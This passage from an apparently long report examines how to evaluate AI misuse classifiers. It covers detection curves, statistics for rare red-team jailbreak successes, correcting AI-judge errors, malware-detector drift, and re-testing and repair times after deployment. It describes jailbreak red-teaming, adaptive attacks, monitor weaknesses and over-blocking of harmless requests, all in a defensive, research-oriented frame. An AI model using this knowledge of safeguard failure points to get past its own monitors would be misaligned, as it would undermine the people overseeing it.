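|---|---|---|---|
| Detection at the largest budget | 20% | 50% | B |
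| Average height of the curve, each tenfold increase counting equally | 79% | 77% | A |
| Average height of the curve, each query counting equally | 54% | 64% | B |
| Queries before detection falls below 90% | about 2,600 | 100 | A |
| Queries before detection falls to 50% | about 32,000 | 100,000 | B |

The average height of the curve, which is the area under it divided by its width, depends on how the tester scales the horizontal axis. If each query counts equally, budgets between 10,000 and 100,000 get 90% of the weight in the average. The budget at which protection fails is easier to interpret, because a company can compare it with how many queries an attacker could send before losing their accounts. But what counts as failure should be decided before the test, because a developer who decides after seeing the curves can pick the winner.

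*Forgeable Confirmation in Automated Computer Security Testing* (Fujiyama and Shamim, 2026) uses several of these summaries together. It measures how much of a website's response someone must control to make a tool wrongly confirm that an attack on the site has worked. A simple rule failed at 2% control, and AI judges failed at a median of 50%. The paper also classifies each curve as flat, gradual or a cliff, which is useful because a single failure point describes a cliff well but not a gradual decline.

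The measured failure points also depended on the attack. With a fixed set of inputs, the rule failed at about 6 characters and the judges at about 157. With a search for the shortest input that worked in each case, the simplest rules failed at 3 characters and the judges at medians of 20 to 79. A measured failure point is therefore an upper limit on the length needed to make a classifier fail, and two classifiers' limits are comparable only if the search was equally thorough against both.

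Comparing classifiers also requires summarizing their results across attack families. The average detection rate is the right summary if the attacker picks a technique at random, and the rate on the worst family is right if the attacker knows which technique works. For a classifier guarding against catastrophic misuse, the second assumption is more realistic. All three monitors in the table above do poorly on that measure. On insecure code, the guard alone caught none of the examples, the perplexity combination caught 0.1%, and the Mahalanobis combination caught 1.8%.

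The catch rate for the worst family is also the noisiest measure. Suppose a classifier catches exactly 90% of attacks in every family, and the tester tries 50 attacks from each of 12 families. By chance alone, the lowest of the 12 measured rates will average about 83%. A classifier tested on more families, or on fewer attacks per family, will therefore look worse on average than an identical classifier.

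### When successes are rare

A different difficulty in comparing strong classifiers is that attackers hardly ever succeed. Red-teamers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries to Anthropic's last-generation system and one in 198,000 queries to its production system. These are rates of 18.7 and 5.1 per million queries, so the older system looks nearly four times as easy to break.

A conditional binomial test shows how strong this evidence is. There were 14 vulnerabilities in all, and the production system received 22.2% of the queries. If the systems were equally hard to break, each vulnerability would have had a 22.2% chance of turning up in the production system. The chance of at most one doing so is:

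p = 0.778¹⁴ + 14 × 0.222 × 0.778¹³ ≈ 0.15

A difference at least this large in the production system's favour would therefore arise about one time in seven even if the systems were equally strong. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two rates runs from about 0.6 to more than 150. The two-stage cascade had five vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. Comparing the production system with it gives a p-value of about 0.5, so these counts provide almost no evidence about which is stronger.

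If the true rates were 18.7 and 5.1 per million, a firm ranking would take about 850,000 queries to each system, enough for an 80% chance of a p-value below 0.05. If the newer system were only twice as hard to break as the old one, testers would need about two million queries per system. Distinguishing the cascade from the production system at their observed rates would take about six million per system. Anthropic's four bounties drew about 1.7 million queries in total.

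These figures assume that queries are independent, but red-teamers usually refine their previous query, and someone who finds one weakness may report several versions of it. The evidence is therefore weaker than a p of 0.15 suggests, and the true requirements are larger. It would be better to assign red-teamers to the systems at random during the same weeks and analyse the results by person.

Another flaw in the query count is that it depends partly on how strict the classifier is. Cunningham and colleagues included queries only from users who had more than 5% of their queries refused, to exclude people who were using the free access for other purposes. A stricter classifier pushes more users over 5%, which adds queries to the count and lowers the number of vulnerabilities per query.

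Larger differences are much easier to establish. The random search by Timm and colleagues puts the share of combinations that were universal jailbreaks at about 5.0% to 8.0% for Grok 4.5 and 1.1% to 2.8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro (95% intervals). These intervals don't overlap, so Gemini was clearly harder to break with this set of techniques.

### Errors in grading

A person, or more often an AI model, has to judge whether each answer was harmful, and errors in those judgments can hide the difference between two classifiers. Maple and colleagues had AI judges grade answers from eight open-weight models. Measured against human labels, the judges marked 16.4% of harmful answers as safe and 37.9% of safe answers as harmful.

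Suppose a system gives harmful answers to 5% of attacks. Judges with these error rates would flag 83.6% of those answers and 37.9% of the answers to the other 95% of attacks, and so report a failure rate of about 40%. For a system that failed twice as often, they would report about 42%, only about two percentage points more.

Epidemiologists have had a correction for this since 1978, when Rogan and Gladen published a way to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) writes it for failure rates as:

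true rate = (observed rate − judge's FPR) / (judge's TPR − judge's FPR)

In the example, this gives (40.2 − 37.9) / (83.6 − 37.9), which is 5% again. According to *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026), the correction becomes unstable when the denominator is small, as it is for a weak judge. If people had labelled 500 safe answers to measure the judges' FPR, the margin of error on the 37.9% would be about four points, and the corrected failure rate could be anywhere from below zero to 13%. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval to publish with the corrected rate, and a method of dividing the human labelling between harmful and safe answers to narrow that interval.

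The correction fails on MLCommons's own results. The judges flagged as harmful the answers to 11.1% of plain requests and 18.7% of attacks. Both are below 37.9%, so the formula gives negative failure rates. The error rates therefore can't hold for the whole benchmark. One likely reason is that the 859 human-labelled answers were harder to judge than typical answers in the full run, many of which may have been plain refusals.

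MLCommons grades each system relative to a fixed reference system, partly because using the same judges for both should absorb some of the error they share. Maple and colleagues, who give this reason, caution that errors may vary between systems and not cancel. A system is "Good" if its failure rate is between 0.5 and 1.5 times the reference's, "Fair" up to 3 times, and "Poor" beyond that.

However, dividing by a reference system's failure rate doesn't remove false flags, even if their rate is the same for every system. Suppose the judges had the measured error rates and the reference system actually failed 5% of the time. A system that failed 15% of the time should be graded "Poor", but the judges would report 45% for it and 40% for the reference, a ratio of 1.1, which would make it "Good". A system that failed every time would be only "Fair". The ranking would still be correct, but the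 grades wouldn't mean much. Subtracting the reference's rate would work better, because a shared false-flag rate cancels out.

Even the ranking of systems is reliable only if the judges make the same mistakes on every system. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* points out that reusing one calibration for several models depends on this assumption. The judges that Timm and colleagues used wrongly flagged 4.6% of safe answers from Gemini 3.1 Pro and under 3% from every other model. This gap hardly matters when the models differ so much in jailbreaks, but it would matter a great deal between two systems that each fail 1% of the time. Testers should have people label a sample from each system, concentrating on the answers that the judges flagged.

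### Comparing from outside

An outsider with all the right statistics would still have to deal with policies, guarded models and traffic that differ from company to company.

Differences in policy are probably the easiest of these to handle. A tester can restrict the main comparison to requests that both companies clearly forbid or clearly allow, and report the disputed ones separately. A tester can also grade answers before applying any policy, as Maple and colleagues do. Their graders give each answer two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far it treats the harmful act as acceptable and one for how far it helps somebody carry it out. A written rule then turns the two scores into a verdict. A tester could apply each company's policy to the same graded answers and see how much of a difference in failure rates comes from the policy.

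The guarded model's effect is harder to separate from the classifier's. Three of the large models that Maple and colleagues tested gave fewer harmful answers under attack than to plain requests. They may have recognised the attacks or failed to understand the disguised requests, and the results don't show which. A classifier guarding an easily confused model would get credit for harmful answers that the model's confusion prevented. Testers could avoid this by running both classifiers on the same stored exchanges, but not with a classifier like Anthropic's production system, which relies partly on a probe of the model it protects. In such cases they can only compare complete systems, and should state this in their results.

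The biggest obstacle is that measuring a realistic FPR requires private conversations, which companies can't hand over. Evaluators who work inside the companies might overcome this. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access similar to an employee's. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that METR and three other organisations would work inside the company. In principle, METR could draw a random sample of conversations by the same rule at each company, have the same people review the flagged ones, and publish two realised FPRs without releasing any conversations. It could also run a private set of test conversations through both systems, which would help separate differences between the classifiers from differences between the companies' users.

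This would require both companies to include misuse classifiers in the evaluators' work. OpenAI's assessors each have an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. Anthropic can't veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. A false-positive rate reveals little about how to evade a classifier, so neither company would have a good security reason to redact it. Detection rates for particular attack families are more sensitive, so the evaluators might have to publish them without naming the families.

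No official body seems to have prescribed a false-positive limit or an attack budget for misuse classifiers. The UK AI Security Institute's principles for safeguard evaluation leave the false-positive limit open. The nearest thing to a rule is a private standard, FAR.AI's Minimal Standard for Safeguards, under which no known or easily discovered combination of its listed jailbreaks should reliably get dangerous help from a model. It covers only fixed attacks, leaving adaptive ones to later versions. A model that refused every request would also pass. Maple and colleagues recognise this second problem in their own benchmark, and advise reading its scores alongside measures of the system's capability.

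## Re-testing after deployment

A test result applies to one version of a classifier and the traffic and attackers it faced at the time. After deployment, users find new uses for the AI system, so harmless conversations stop resembling the ones the developer used to set the threshold. Attackers switch to new methods. The developer also replaces the model that the classifier protects, often within months.

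Malware researchers call such changes drift, and they can make a detector much less accurate. In *Moirae* (2026), one detector trained on Android apps from 2011 to 2016 correctly classified 92.5% of apps from 2017 but only 61.5% of apps from 2021.

### Training on the past and testing on the future

*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured how much published results depended on ignoring when apps appeared. It tested two well-known detectors, DREBIN and MaMaDroid, on about 130,000 Android apps from 2014 to 2016. With a random split between training and test apps, as in many earlier papers, the F1 scores were 0.91 for DREBIN and 0.83 for MaMaDroid. When the detectors were trained on apps from 2014 and tested on apps from 2015 and 2016, the scores fell to 0.58 and 0.32. A random split lets a detector train on some members of a malware family and then be tested on their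 close relatives, even if the family didn't exist at the start of the period.

They proposed three rules:

1. Every training item must be older than every test item.
2. The harmful and harmless items in each test period must come from that same period.
3. The test set must contain about the same share of harmful items as real use does.

A developer could easily break the second rule with AI conversations. If the harmful examples came from red-teaming an old model and the harmless ones from last week's traffic, a classifier could score well just by recognising the old model's style.

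To summarise performance over N test periods, such as months, Pendlebury and colleagues use the area under the performance-over-time curve, or AUT:

AUT = [1 / (N − 1)] × sum of (f(k) + f(k + 1)) / 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

Here f(k) is the performance in period k. If a classifier caught 95%, 90%, 80% and 60% of attacks in four successive months, its AUT would be 82.5%. A classifier that caught 82.5% every month would have the same AUT but be far more useful by the end, so testers should publish the curve as well. Pendlebury and colleagues mostly use F1 for f, which mixes misses with false alarms. Plotting the detection rate and the realised FPR separately would be better for a misuse classifier.

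Training on older samples and testing on newer ones also changed the detectors' ranking. MaMaDroid had the highest published F1 of the three but the lowest AUT over two years, at 0.32. A neural network had the highest AUT, at 0.64, although DREBIN did better for the first few months. An operator who retrains every quarter might therefore prefer DREBIN, and one who can't retrain might prefer the network.

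Even tests that follow these rules can mislead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (Chow, D'Onghia and colleagues, 2025) compared two Android datasets that follow them and cover the same years. All five detectors scored higher on the same dataset. One reason was that that dataset's curators had counted an app as malware only if at least 15 antivirus products flagged it. When Chow and colleagues rebuilt the dataset with a minimum of two products, the best detector's AUT over the last 18 months fell from 0.84 to 0.68.

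Another reason is "temporal luck". The table gives the AUT of three detectors on the harder dataset when trained on one year's data and tested on the next year's.

| Detector | 2014, then 2015 | 2015, then 2016 | 2016, then 2017 | 2017, then 2018 | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DREBIN | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.06 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
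| MalScan | 0.45 | 0.42 | 0.53 | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.16 |

A researcher who tested only on 2018 data would have concluded MalScan was the best of the three. Chow and colleagues recommend reporting the mean and standard deviation over several splits. They also found that 95% of the Android datasets they surveyed violated at least three of their recommendations.

A larger replication, *The Illusion of Success* (Tegegn and Rubin, 2026), reached a similar conclusion after running six detectors on 18 splits of apps from 2011 to 2023. On one of its two collections, F1 ranged from 65.1% to 93.5% depending on the period, and every detector beat the others on some measure in at least one split. A deliberately crude classifier that used only the apps' package names did about as well as the real detectors. An AI developer could get a similarly misleading result if it tested a classifier during a few months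 when nobody invented a new kind of jailbreak.

### Drift and deliberate attacks together

Retraining on recent malware keeps a detector current, but it doesn't necessarily make it resistant to attack. Li, Akil and Bertino (2026) tested for both in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* Their detector turns each Windows program into an image. For five months in 2024, they updated it each month with 500 newly labelled files and tested it on the following month's malware. They compared nine configurations, one undefended and eight trained on altered malware, at false-positive rates of 0.5%, 1% and 2%.

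One attack, PGD, changes the image's pixel values slightly, using full knowledge of the detector. The other, MalGuise, edits the program while keeping it working, using only the detector's score. The table gives percentages averaged over the five months and three FPRs, for four of the nine configurations.

| Altered malware used in training | PGD success, small budget | PGD success, large budget | MalGuise success | Unaltered malware caught |
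|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 100 | 12.9 | 70.3 |
| PGD, small budget, old and new files | 3.2 | 75.9 | 13.8 | 66.6 |
| MalGuise, new files only | 100 | 100 | 5.1 | 70.0 |
| MalGuise, old and new files | 100 | 100 | 3.2 | 31.3 |

Training against PGD cut that attack's success from 100% to 3.2%, and training against MalGuise cut MalGuise's success from about 13% to 5.1%. But neither defence worked against the other attack. The 3.2% for PGD holds only at the small budget used in training. Training at the large budget cut PGD's success at that budget to 12.1%, but the detector then caught only 57.5% of unaltered malware.

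The last row shows why an attack success rate should be reported with a detection rate. Li and colleagues attacked only malware that all nine configurations had detected before it was altered. This makes the comparison of attacks fair, but the success rate doesn't count malware that a configuration misses even when it is unaltered. If the same success rates applied to all the malware each configuration detected, the third would catch about 66% of malware altered by MalGuise and the fourth about 30%. The fourth also took 18.4 hours to update each month, compared with 0.76 hours for the third.

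The study can't show whether false alarms increased over time, because its harmless files had no dates and the researchers assumed that such files don't change. AI companies are better able to measure this, since their traffic is dated.

Two other studies suggest that robustness must be renewed regularly. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* (2026) found that Android detectors resisted attacks less well as the gap between training and test years grew. Retraining on all the earlier years helped but didn't fully restore their resistance. In *REPLICANT* (2026), a standard update for drift raised the attack success rate against an attack-hardened detector from under 1% to around 20%. Repeating the training against attacks with each update avoided most of this loss.

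### How repairs shift the operating point

Between major releases, developers patch particular mistakes. Raff and colleagues give the clearest account of the side effects, in a study that let customers correct a detector's false alarms on 58 difficult Office documents. When a customer reports a false alarm, their method makes the smallest change to the model's final layer that puts the document clearly on the harmless side. About 2.5 corrections were enough, on average, to deal with all 58, and the share wrongly flagged fell from 58.6% to 4.3%. Customers would otherwise have waited weeks or months for an ordinary update.

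But each correction lowered the scores of other files too. With the threshold unchanged, the FPR on the general test set fell from 0.1% to about 0.001%, and the detection rate fell from about 58% to 28%. Resetting the threshold for an FPR of 0.1% restored detection to 58%, and the 58 repaired documents still passed. A vendor that checked only those documents would not have noticed that the detection rate had fallen by half.

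The correctable detector was also much weaker before any corrections. The original production detector caught 99.65% of malware at a similar FPR, but flagged all 58 documents. Raff and colleagues therefore suggest switching a customer to the correctable one only after a serious false alarm. They also estimate the damage from each correction before accepting it, in case the customer has mislabelled a file. An AI company that updated its classifier in response to users' complaints would need a similar check, because attackers could submit false complaints.

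Retraining a classifier on attacks it missed tends to raise its FPR, because it learns to give higher scores to anything similar, including some harmless requests. If the developer then raises the threshold to bring the FPR back down, the classifier may miss attacks it used to catch. Li and colleagues suggest running several detectors, each trained against a different attack, and flagging a file if any of them flags it. Two detectors with an FPR of 1% each could then have a combined FPR of up to 2%.

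Training on new examples may also protect only against the attack that produced them. In *Phantomware*, Rullo (2026) makes this criticism of training on altered malware and adds that defenders have few samples early in a new campaign.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tried to overcome the shortage of jailbreak examples. They took one successful example of each of six attack strategies, had a language model write 1,000 variations on each strategy, and trained a classifier on the results. Attack success fell more than 240-fold on the same strategies and more than 15-fold on variants the classifier hadn't seen. They reset the threshold to hold the refusal rate steady, and refusals of harmless WildChat prompts rose only slightly. This result may make the method look better than it is, because they had also trained on other harmless WildChat prompts, and they acknowledge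 that the classifier may partly have adapted to that dataset. They also assume that the company can recognise a successful jailbreak afterwards, which is often the harder part.

### Weekly updates against real jailbreaks

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, tested the effect of updating a classifier, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A classifier trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later. Retraining it every week cut the overall miss rate from 4% to 0.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%.

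For these updates, the classifier labelled each week's prompts itself and then trained on those labels. This worked as well as using human labels because the jailbreaks changed slowly. However, the classifier could label an entirely new attack as harmless and so train itself to miss it. Piet and colleagues therefore added a second detector, which separates a suspected jailbreak from the request it carries and tries the jailbreak on known harmful questions. It missed 4.1% of jailbreaks even at an FPR of 1%, but it found some new kinds that the retrained classifier had missed.

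These results are encouraging for detecting jailbreaks that people share online. They provide little evidence about skilled attackers, because the study assumes that attackers don't know about the classifier or adapt to it. An FPR of 0.1% on this collection also amounts to at most 20 false alarms, which is too few to estimate the rate precisely.

Skilled testers can work faster than a weekly update. The think-tank analysis *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (CNAS, 2026) reports that UK AISI developed a jailbreak for single exchanges with Fable 5 within hours and extended it to longer agent tasks within days. Anthropic says that US and UK government testers built a system that turned a weak jailbreak into a universal one, and that the company is using the result to improve its safeguards.

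### What to measure again

A change of threshold is the simplest case. The classifier's scores stay the same, so the developer can recalculate the detection rate on stored attacks and the FPR on harmless traffic, which should be recent, without running anything again. Stored attacks are less reliable for predicting what adaptive attackers will do, because somebody who got past the old threshold had no reason to keep searching and might get past a stricter one with a little more work. Anthropic describes its thresholds as including a "safety margin" of probably harmless requests that it blocks on purpose. Each time it changes the margin, it should publish the new FPR and detection rate.

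When the policy changes, the correct labels change too. If the classifier kept flagging requests to find software vulnerabilities, which Fable 5.1 now allows, those flags would count as false alarms instead of hits. Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. A test set that recorded each request's category as well as the verdict would let the developer apply a new policy to old data without relabelling everything. The developer would still need new test attacks for anything the policy newly forbids.

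Replacing the guarded model requires more work. A classifier that reads only users' messages will give the same messages the same scores, but one that reads replies will receive different text. The new model may refuse more attacks on its own, or give more useful answers to those that get through. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports that the AI security company 0DIN had 130 working jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.7, 91 for Opus 4.8 and 11 for Fable 5. The Fable 5 count is a minimum because Anthropic suspended the model before 0DIN had finished. It also doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the model and how much from its stricter classifiers. Re-running known attacks like this takes little effort and can reveal weaknesses that persist from one model to the next.

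A probe is tied even more closely to its model. It reads activations, the numbers the model computes while processing text, and what those numbers represent depends on how the model was trained. If the new model produces more or fewer of them, the old probe can't run. If the count is the same, as it may be after further training of the same model, the probe will run, but its scores may no longer mean the same thing. The old threshold could then give a very different FPR without any visible error.

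The developer therefore has to run stored conversations through the new model, train a new probe on the resulting activations and set a new threshold. Piet and colleagues point out that a separate classifier can be updated much more often than the model it protects. A company can also retrain a probe without changing the model, but each model it offers needs its own probe. Anthropic's production system includes a probe, so its red-teaming result applies only to that system on Sonnet 4.5, and a later model with a new probe needs its own test.

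### Time to repair

If some attacks will always get through, the harm depends partly on how long each one keeps working. Suppose attackers find six universal jailbreaks a year for one classifier, and its developer fixes each within a day. For another classifier they find only one, but its developer takes 30 days to fix it. The first classifier is open to a known attack for at most six days a year, and the second for 30. Comparing only the number of jailbreaks found would favour the second.

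Developers already treat a fast response as part of their defence. Anthropic listed rapid response among its safeguards in a May 2025 report, and the company's draft scale for grading jailbreaks allows a higher grade when no fix is likely soon. It would make sense to publish repair times, but only beside detection rates, because an AI company can't take back an answer the way a malware scanner can remove a file it missed last week. Even if a flaw is fixed within a day, that may be long enough for someone to get dangerous information about a pathogen.

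The figure also depends on when counting starts. Barton-Cooper and Gleave (2026) say in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here’s How to Fix It* that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know of it, but that researchers lack a safe and reliable way to report one. A company that counted only from the day it confirmed a report would leave out any delay before then, and one that never looked for jailbreaks might have no slow repairs to disclose. Developers should give separate dates for the first known use, the report, the fix and an outside check that the fix works.

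The suspension of Fable 5 shows how these dates can differ. CNAS writes that the US government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the reported jailbreak. The model was offline by 16 June 2026 and still offline on 26 June, but talks with the government were under way, so the length of the outage doesn't show how long the technical repair took. The new classifier then flagged more harmless requests, which can't be seen from a repair time alone. A developer could fix almost any jailbreak within minutes by blocking the whole subject, so each repair time should be reported with the FPR before and after the repair.

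Evaluators should separately measure how long false alarms take to fix. After Fable 5 launched in June, biologists waited about two months for the August update that relaxed its safeguards.
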